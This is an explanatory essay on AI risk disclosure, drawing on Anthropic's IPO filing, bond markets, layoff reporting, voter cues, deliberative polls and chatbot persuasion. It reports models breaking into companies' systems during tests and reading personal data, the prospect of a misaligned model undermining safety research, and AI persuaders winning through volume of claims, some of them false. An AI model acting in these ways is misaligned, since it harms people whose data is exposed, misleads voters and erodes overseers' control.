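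Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). At 240 words a minute, Anthropic's would take almost five hours to read.

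A long list of risks isn't good evidence that a company is being candid. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, points out that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Listing them also protects the company, because investors can't easily sue over a danger it clearly described.

The prospectus is much more specific about some risks than others.

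| Subject | What Anthropic tells investors | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Conditions such as misuse or high autonomy, but no probability or date in the quoted warnings |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident | No estimate of the cost in the quoted warning |
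| Break-ins by its models | Four models got into real companies' systems during tests | Describes how one became an administrator and read someone's personal information |
| Misuse by hackers | A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in a 2025 campaign | About 30 targets and a few successful intrusions |
| Computing costs | Anthropic must make large payments even if demand falls | Amounts and dates for individual contracts |

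Nolan (2026) reports the insurance warning in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the hacking campaign. Anthropic is most precise about contracts and past events, which it can document. It has no comparable record for extinction, but it could have published the range of its executives' estimates. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

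Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both could be right, since Anthropic described more risk to investors than other companies do, but less than its chief executive has described in public.

The more useful warnings concern how Anthropic works. It tells investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the safety research. It also admits that its models' abilities may outpace its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. An investor can learn from this that the company's commercial success depends on an activity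 it considers dangerous.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not everyone else. For example, he found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. Anthropic also lists its own openness as a risk, because opponents could use its public statements about AI against it in court.

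Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people it affects as well as its shareholders. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, which gives the proposal some legal basis. Chakravorti has an interest in the idea because he runs a register of AI risks that such a statement could draw on. The statement would address the main gap in materiality, but outsiders would still need a way to verify it.

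### What market prices can reveal

The warnings did not deter investors. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they closed the first day at just over $97. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributes investors' recent worries about AI to enormous spending and debt and doubts about eventual returns.

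A high share price shows that investors expect a company to make money. It doesn't show whether they expect AI to make most people richer or to put them out of work, because an AI company could profit either way.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that interest rates are more informative. Their argument is that people who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now. If everyone saves less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Expectations of either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe should therefore raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

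A simple version of the standard formula for the real interest rate, r, is r = ρ + γg + δ. Here ρ is people's impatience, γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer, g is the expected growth in consumption, and δ is the chance of extinction each year.

Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and expected growth is 2%. With no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. It rises to 8% if people expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, or to 11% if they instead expect AI to raise growth to 10%. If they expect that boom to begin only in 20 years, the rate on a 30-year loan is the average of 20 years at 3% and 10 years at 11%, or about 5.7%.

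Long-term real rates were far below such levels in 2023, when Chow and his co-authors first made the argument. They concluded that markets expected neither a boom nor a catastrophe from AI in the next few decades. Rates also respond to government debt, central banks and the age of the population, so a later rise wouldn't prove that investors had changed their minds about AI.

A common objection is that nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Suppose that if humanity survives, a share will be worth either $200 or $50, with equal probability, and a bond will pay $100. The share is worth $125 on average, or 1.25 times as much as the bond. A 20% chance of extinction, which would leave both worth nothing, lowers the averages to $100 and $80, but the share is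 still worth 1.25 times as much. Investors therefore can't infer the risk of extinction by comparing the two prices.

Chow and his co-authors reply that someone who expects extinction can still benefit beforehand by borrowing and spending. This is true, but banks limit how much people can borrow, and anyone who is wrong about the date has to repay the loan. Few people would take that risk for a few years of higher spending. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence against an expected boom, which investors can profit from predicting, than against an expected catastrophe.

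The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond markets around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall, although theory implies they should rise if a new model makes a boom or a catastrophe seem more likely. Investors may have lowered their forecasts for growth, or decided that extreme outcomes were less likely. Neither explanation is well established, because there were few releases to study.

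### What a perfectly informed investor could do

An investor who knew exactly how dangerous Anthropic's models were could sell her shares, but that wouldn't make the models safer. If enough investors sold, the share price would fall and it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. That pressure would take time to work, because Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its listing. It would matter more over several years, since The Korea Times puts the company's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion.

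Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders on general matters, because a company the founders own holds a single special share with 50.1% of those votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect a majority of the board. Anthropic warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). This structure could keep investors who want faster growth from weakening safety, but it also limits investors who want more caution.

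Investors with money in many companies have the strongest financial reason to want caution. Suppose an investor has $1 million in shares, including $20,000 in Anthropic. A project would raise Anthropic's value by 10% but has a 1% chance of causing a crisis that cuts the value of all her other shares by 30%. She would gain $2,000 on Anthropic and lose an average of $2,940 on the rest. She should oppose the project, although someone who owned only Anthropic shares would support it.

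With perfect information, the investor would know the project was bad for her, but she couldn't stop it with her votes. She could lobby the founders, join other large investors in refusing to fund Anthropic, or support regulation.

### What workers would need to know

A worker needs to know which of her tasks AI can do, when it will do them cheaply enough, and whether her own employer plans to use it. Public information gets worse as these questions become more specific.

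| Question | Best available source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks can AI do? | Test results and data on how people use AI | How well it would do them in a particular job |
| When will AI do them? | Expert forecasts | Agreement, since forecasts differ by decades |
| Does my employer plan to use it? | Announcements by managers | Usually any duty to announce a plan early |
| Did AI cause these layoffs? | New York's layoff notices | A reliable answer from employers |

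AI developers could help most with the first question. Anthropic publishes an economic index with combined data on how people use its Claude models, and in its prospectus it commits $200 million to studying economic changes with governments (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). But an accountant can't learn from the index, or from a system card, what her own firm plans to do.

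A national average can lead an accountant to the wrong decision about retraining. Suppose retraining costs $10,000 and would save her $40,000 if she lost her job, so retraining is worthwhile if her chance of losing the job is above 25%. If all she knows is that 10% of accountants will lose their jobs, she shouldn't retrain. But if all the losses will be at one-fifth of firms, each of which plans to cut half its accountants, then accountants at those firms should retrain, for an average gain of $10,000, and the others should not. Knowing which firms have such plans would be worth an average of $2,000 to each accountant, while the national figure, though correct, would help none of them.

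### New York's question about automation

New York requires many employers to file a notice 90 days before a mass layoff, compared with 60 days under federal law. Since March 2025, the state's form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

In early 2026, nearly a year after New York added the question, Bloomberg reported that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million job cuts across the United States in 2025, and employers had publicly cited AI for about 55,000 of them, or less than 5%. Some of the New York companies may therefore have been right not to answer yes, but it would be surprising if automation had played no part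 in any of their layoffs.

Employers have little reason to tell the state that AI contributed to layoffs. Doing so could bring bad publicity and anger the remaining staff, and the state can't easily disprove a denial. AI's role may also be unclear. A company might cut staff to pay for computers, or lay off people in one department because AI has made another more productive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce within a few years. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs that October, he said AI wasn't really the reason yet.

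Employers may also exaggerate the role of AI when they talk to investors, because a layoff sounds better as a sign of efficiency than as a response to weak sales. A worker who hears both accounts can't tell which is more accurate.

Layoff notices also miss jobs that employers never fill. If a firm stops hiring graduates because AI can do their work, it lays nobody off, so it has nothing to report.

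A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would cover some of these missing jobs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. The Department of Labor would publish summaries. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If passed, it would still rely on employers to decide whether AI was the cause.

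### Disputed evidence on young workers

Economists can look for the effects of AI without asking employers about their motives. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

A 19% gap compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Suppose each group of occupations began with 1,000 young workers. The gap would be 19% if the exposed group fell to 810 and the other stayed the same, or if the exposed group stayed at 1,000 and the other grew to about 1,235.

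Remote work might lead employers to hire fewer beginners even without AI. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, where new staff may be harder to train. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company got less feedback on their code when they worked away from their teammates, and that junior engineers were affected most.

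In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't easily do remotely. This makes remote work less likely to explain the whole gap, though it could still explain part of it. Interest rates rose and technology companies slowed their hiring at about the time ChatGPT began to spread, so economists also have to separate the effects of those changes from AI's.

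Wu's September 2026 analysis found no spike in unemployment among graduates. This can be true alongside the 19% gap if most of the affected graduates find other work or return to university. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 graduates would normally enter highly exposed jobs, and 19% of those jobs, or 38, disappear. If 30 of the 38 graduates find other work, five return to university and three remain unemployed, the unemployment rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to look like a spike. The 30 may still have taken jobs that pay less or don't use their degrees.

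A student choosing a career could reasonably conclude that entry-level jobs in some exposed fields are harder to get than they used to be. She can't tell from the evidence whether AI is the main cause or whether they will keep getting harder to get.

### What a perfectly informed worker could do

A worker who knew that her job would disappear in 18 months could retrain, save money or look for another job before her colleagues did. She would need time, money and an occupation that was still hiring. If thousands of accountants learned the same thing and all retrained as nurses, they would compete for the same places and some would have wasted their money.

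Workers can do more with information if they can bargain together. American employers must give a union the information it needs to negotiate, and must usually bargain over the effects of a layoff even when they don't have to bargain over the decision. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won contracts that require casinos to give advance notice of new technology that could affect jobs, and to provide training and severance pay. This notice is more useful than New York's form because workers get it while they can still influence what happens.

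Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Most of the others have no legal right to see their employer's plans for AI and no organised way to change them. Perfect information would mainly give those workers time to prepare, unless they could also persuade the government to require consultation or pay for retraining.

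## How voters can decide without technical knowledge

Workers who want paid retraining and people who want stricter rules for dangerous models need government action, and voters choose governments. Few voters will read a system card or learn how a language model works. Political theorists have argued for a century about whether people without technical knowledge should make such decisions.

### The case against uninformed voters

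The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that citizens respond to simplified pictures of a world they can't observe, and that nobody has time to study every question a government faces. He wanted specialists to establish the facts and officials to decide. The public would step in only occasionally, to back one side in a dispute.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens are entitled to a competent electorate, much as a defendant is entitled to a competent jury, because a bad vote mostly harms other people. One option he discusses is giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

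The common argument that ignorant votes cancel out can fail if those votes lean even slightly the wrong way. Suppose that 20,000 of a million voters know which of two policies is better. If the other 980,000 choose at random, their votes split almost evenly and the informed 2% decide the result. But if the others favor the worse policy by 52% to 48%, it leads by about 39,000 votes among them and wins. Errors about AI seem to lean one way. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, more people agreed than disagreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do.

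A problem with Brennan's remedy is that somebody has to choose what the test covers. Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety were generally less worried about catastrophe. A test on machine learning might therefore give extra votes to sceptics, while a test on AI safety would give them to people who are worried. Even a perfect test would leave the electorate divided, because the best-informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of almost 100.

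### What citizens can judge

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Citizens don't need to understand how a policy works to judge what it does to them and what they want from it.

Much of AI policy depends on value judgements. An expert might estimate that slowing AI by two years would lower the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point but delay new medicines that would save a million lives. Nothing in computer science determines whether that is a good trade. Americans seem to see a role for both scientific and value judgements. When Eom and colleagues asked them how to divide public debate about AI policy, respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values.

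Dewey's argument works better for risks that voters can respond to after the harm occurs. A worker can feel the effects of a layoff and vote against the politicians who failed to prepare for it. With a rare disaster such as an engineered epidemic, voters have to decide how much to spend on prevention before they feel any effects, so they have to rely on somebody's prediction.

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on what other people know is normal and often rational, even for experts. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. AI experts depend on each other in the same way. METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research rested partly on scores OpenAI supplied.

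Hardwig's argument gives voters reason not to be embarrassed about relying on others, but it doesn't help them choose whom to rely on. Experts usually know which of their colleagues do careful work, but voters have to choose between strangers.

### How Californians voted on car insurance

In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated insurance reform measures. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that looked like consumer organisations. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters about what the measures would do, where the industry stood on them and how they had voted.

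Voters who knew little about the ballot measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103, which the industry opposed, the two groups' support differed by less than one percentage point. Support among voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position differed from that of well-informed voters by about 49 points. Someone who wanted cheaper insurance could find out what the insurers wanted and vote the other way. Political scientists call this kind of shortcut a cue.

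The match was probably less exact than it looked, because Lupia's scoring gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank. Under a stricter score, the gap between the two groups is 3 to 8 points across the five measures, compared with 11 to 36 points for voters who had neither kind of knowledge. The pattern still holds, but the cue was not a perfect substitute for knowing the details.

People who vote like informed voters may also fail to vote in line with their own views. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008 as they left the polls. One measure, Proposition 7, would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like people who knew the basic facts about it. But neither group was more likely than uninformed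 voters to vote in line with their stated views on energy.

Most people in every group voted consistently with their views. Those who didn't were mainly supporters of renewable energy who voted no. Burnett and colleagues interpret these no votes as a defence against a complicated proposal, but acknowledge that some of these voters may have understood the measure and thought it was badly designed.

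A cautious voter who rejects a confusing AI safety measure might get the less cautious outcome. A defensive "no" keeps the existing rules, and with few rules in place, AI companies could continue much as before.

### When a cue is reliable

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins argue that a reasoned choice requires only the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, not full information (reported in Newswise, 1998). Advice helps voters make those predictions if the adviser knows the subject and voters have good reason to trust the adviser. That reason can come from shared interests, penalties for lying, a way to verify what the adviser says, or disclosure of how much the adviser is spending.

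A cue from an opponent can be just as useful, provided the voter knows what the opponent wants. The insurers knew the subject, and their interest in higher profits was obvious. AI companies know their subject too, but their interests are harder to identify. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it passed and later asked the state to strengthen it. The Hugging Face attack may have changed the company's mind, or the company may have expected stricter rules to hurt its smaller rivals more than itself.

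Suppose a voter thinks a bill is equally likely to help or harm her. If a group she trusts endorses 80% of helpful bills and 20% of harmful ones, its endorsement raises the chance that the bill would help her from 50% to 80%. If a company with mixed motives endorses 60% of helpful bills and 50% of harmful ones, its endorsement raises the chance only to about 55%. If two equally reliable groups disagree about the bill, the chance remains 50%.

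Disagreement is common in AI policy, and political spending is divided too. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Voters can learn something from knowing who paid for an advertisement, but the name "Leading the Future" doesn't identify its funders, much like the consumer-friendly names in the insurance campaign.

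Party labels don't yet help voters much in deciding about AI risk. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Politicians don't divide neatly by party either. A Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's AI safety bill in California, while a Republican and a Democrat jointly introduced the federal bill on AI and layoffs. If the parties do split, voters will have a simple cue, but it may reflect party loyalty more than anything about AI.

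*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or the industry to set limits on AI. Voters still have to choose between rival experts. An endorsement is more useful when people who normally disagree both give it. If two independent groups, each as reliable as the trusted group in the example, both endorsed the bill, the chance that it would help the voter would rise to about 94%.

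Lippmann suggested looking for the side least willing to submit its claims to an inquiry, which takes no technical knowledge. A voter can find out whether a company lets outside evaluators publish without permission and whether it answers a regulator's questions. This openness is a better guide to whether to believe the company than to which policy to support, because an open company can still favour a bad law.

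### What citizens' panels have done

A small sample of citizens can study a question on everyone's behalf instead of relying on cues. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the same survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites evidence that participants in earlier polls learned measurable amounts and that their average opinions often changed.

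| Subject and date | Participants | Organisers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act, October 2025 | 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado | Stanford | Colorado replaced the law, using a plan from a separate working group |
| AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 Americans | Meta and Stanford | Meant to guide developers |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Meta, five other companies and Stanford | Meant to guide companies |
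| AI in healthcare, published June 2026 | Members of the British public | The Health Foundation, for a national commission | Commission promised to use the findings |
| Democracy, including AI, autumn 2026 | About 150 people from all 27 EU countries | European Commission | 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work |

The Colorado exercise had the clearest connection to a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a discussion of proposals in the state's AI Act, which covered software that makes decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. For comparison, the organisers surveyed 340 people who didn't take part. Only 52 participants were from Colorado, so a result of 50% among them could mean anything from 36% to 64% of the state.

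That same month, Colorado's governor assembled a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts, which met in private. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the group agreed unanimously on a new plan in March. In May, weeks before the Act would have taken effect, the state replaced it with a lighter law focused on disclosure (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026)). The working group negotiated the bargain that shaped the law, though the public deliberation may have influenced some of the people involved.

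In the forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. The share of people with no opinion on constant processing fell from 13% to 4%, which shows that people became more willing to answer, but not necessarily that they understood the subject better.

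The other exercises produced broader conclusions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants accepted agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for risky medical or financial ones. They were more open to letting agents act alone if users had to give final approval. Contributors to the British project, described by the country's medicines regulator (MHRA, 2026), wanted checks on AI products to continue after hospitals began using them. The commission's chair said the research would "directly influence" its recommendations, a firmer promise than the European Commission's.

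None of these exercises was mainly about weapons or loss of control. They are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss trade-offs over privacy and convenience, but much weaker evidence that a panel could judge whether to delay a model like Astra.

### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes the briefing materials can influence the result. For the forum on AI glasses, an advisory committee vetted the materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal. The committee also supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions, so any blind spot it had could affect both the materials and the answers. Meta, which sells AI glasses, helped organise the forum.

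After the discussions, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. That share also rose in all nine national samples from Meta's forums in 2023 and 2024. Learning about AI may make people like it more. In a separate controlled study described by Stanford CDDRL, participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. But slanted briefings could produce the same pattern, and comparing participants with a group that reads nothing can't show which explanation is right.

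The choice of questions also matters. Participants considered whether users, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody should set the rules for AI glasses in public. A ban was not one of the five options, although a government that set the rules could presumably impose one.

A more ambitious proposal has the same weakness. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that 100 randomly selected citizens choose the documents that govern how AI models used by the government behave. They would first train for three months, using materials compiled by AI experts in government and industry. The citizens could learn a great deal in that time, but they could also absorb the experts' assumptions.

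Organisers could measure how much a briefing's author influences participants by giving half of them a briefing by the industry and the other half one by its critics, then bringing everyone together to question both. If the two halves ended up with similar views, the author of the briefing would matter less. If they remained far apart, the organisers would know not to present the average as the public's informed view.

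### What opinion polls can establish

Polls are cheaper than panels and can reach far more people, but respondents often haven't formed the opinions they're asked for. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third weren't sure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she thinks of these people as similar to undecided voters. A poll without a "not sure" option wouldn't show how many there are.

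*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) tests whether support for AI rules depends on the wording. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it advocates stronger regulation of advanced AI, so it benefits from finding that voters agree. It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, and the same people answered all of them. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two on every question. This is good evidence that most voters want some oversight, though support for a ban was much less stable.

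| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or have mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent that only 21% did, so readers need to know what other options voters were given. The ban in this poll was also temporary, lasting until research proved such systems safe.

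The most popular idea in the poll, with 86% support, was a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, who would control it or whether anyone knows how to build one. Politicians can take the result as a clear statement of what voters want, as Dewey would, but not as an endorsement of any particular bill.

Polls can also make a concern look more prominent than it is. In the institute's poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. When Pew asked people who saw a high risk from AI to explain why in their own words, 17% mentioned loss of control (about 10% of everyone surveyed), while 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships. People can sincerely agree that a danger is serious without thinking about it much, and they may do little about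 it. Battiston and colleagues found that few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so.

### Asking an AI system to explain

Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot can summarise a 300-page system card, explain a term and answer follow-up questions when a voter asks. Hewitt and colleagues tested how such conversations affect opinions by having 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six AI models. Most discussed policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest discussed travel.

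The policy conversations tended to shift average opinions in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, and the travel conversations did not. This is encouraging, because nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. But unlike the deliberative polls, the chats didn't bring people's views closer together. The published results of those polls may also have been in the models' training data. Half of the 12 topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the companies that built the models have their own interests in that subject.

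The results are more worrying when someone does tell a model to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI models with skilled humans in almost 19,000 text conversations. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the political issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional canvassers did.

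The models seem to have won mainly by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

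When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers voters little protection in an election, because a campaign can time its conversations for the final week. A bigger obstacle for campaigns is getting voters to talk to a chatbot at all. Participants in the study were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

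A voter often can't tell whether a chatbot is meant to explain or to persuade, because she can't see its instructions. A campaign could put a chatbot designed to persuade on a page called "Ask about this bill". The chatbot in the forum on AI glasses avoided part of this problem by using only the vetted briefing, but it also passed on any slant in the briefing.

Voters who use a chatbot can reduce the danger of being misled by asking for a few claims at a time, with sources they can open, and for the best case on each side. Comparing models from rival companies may expose some errors, but not those the models share because they were trained on the same data. A chatbot is therefore most useful for questions whose answers a voter can check, such as what a bill requires and who would enforce it. It is much less useful for deciding whether the risk of a catastrophe is 1% or 50%, because there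 is no agreed answer to check against.
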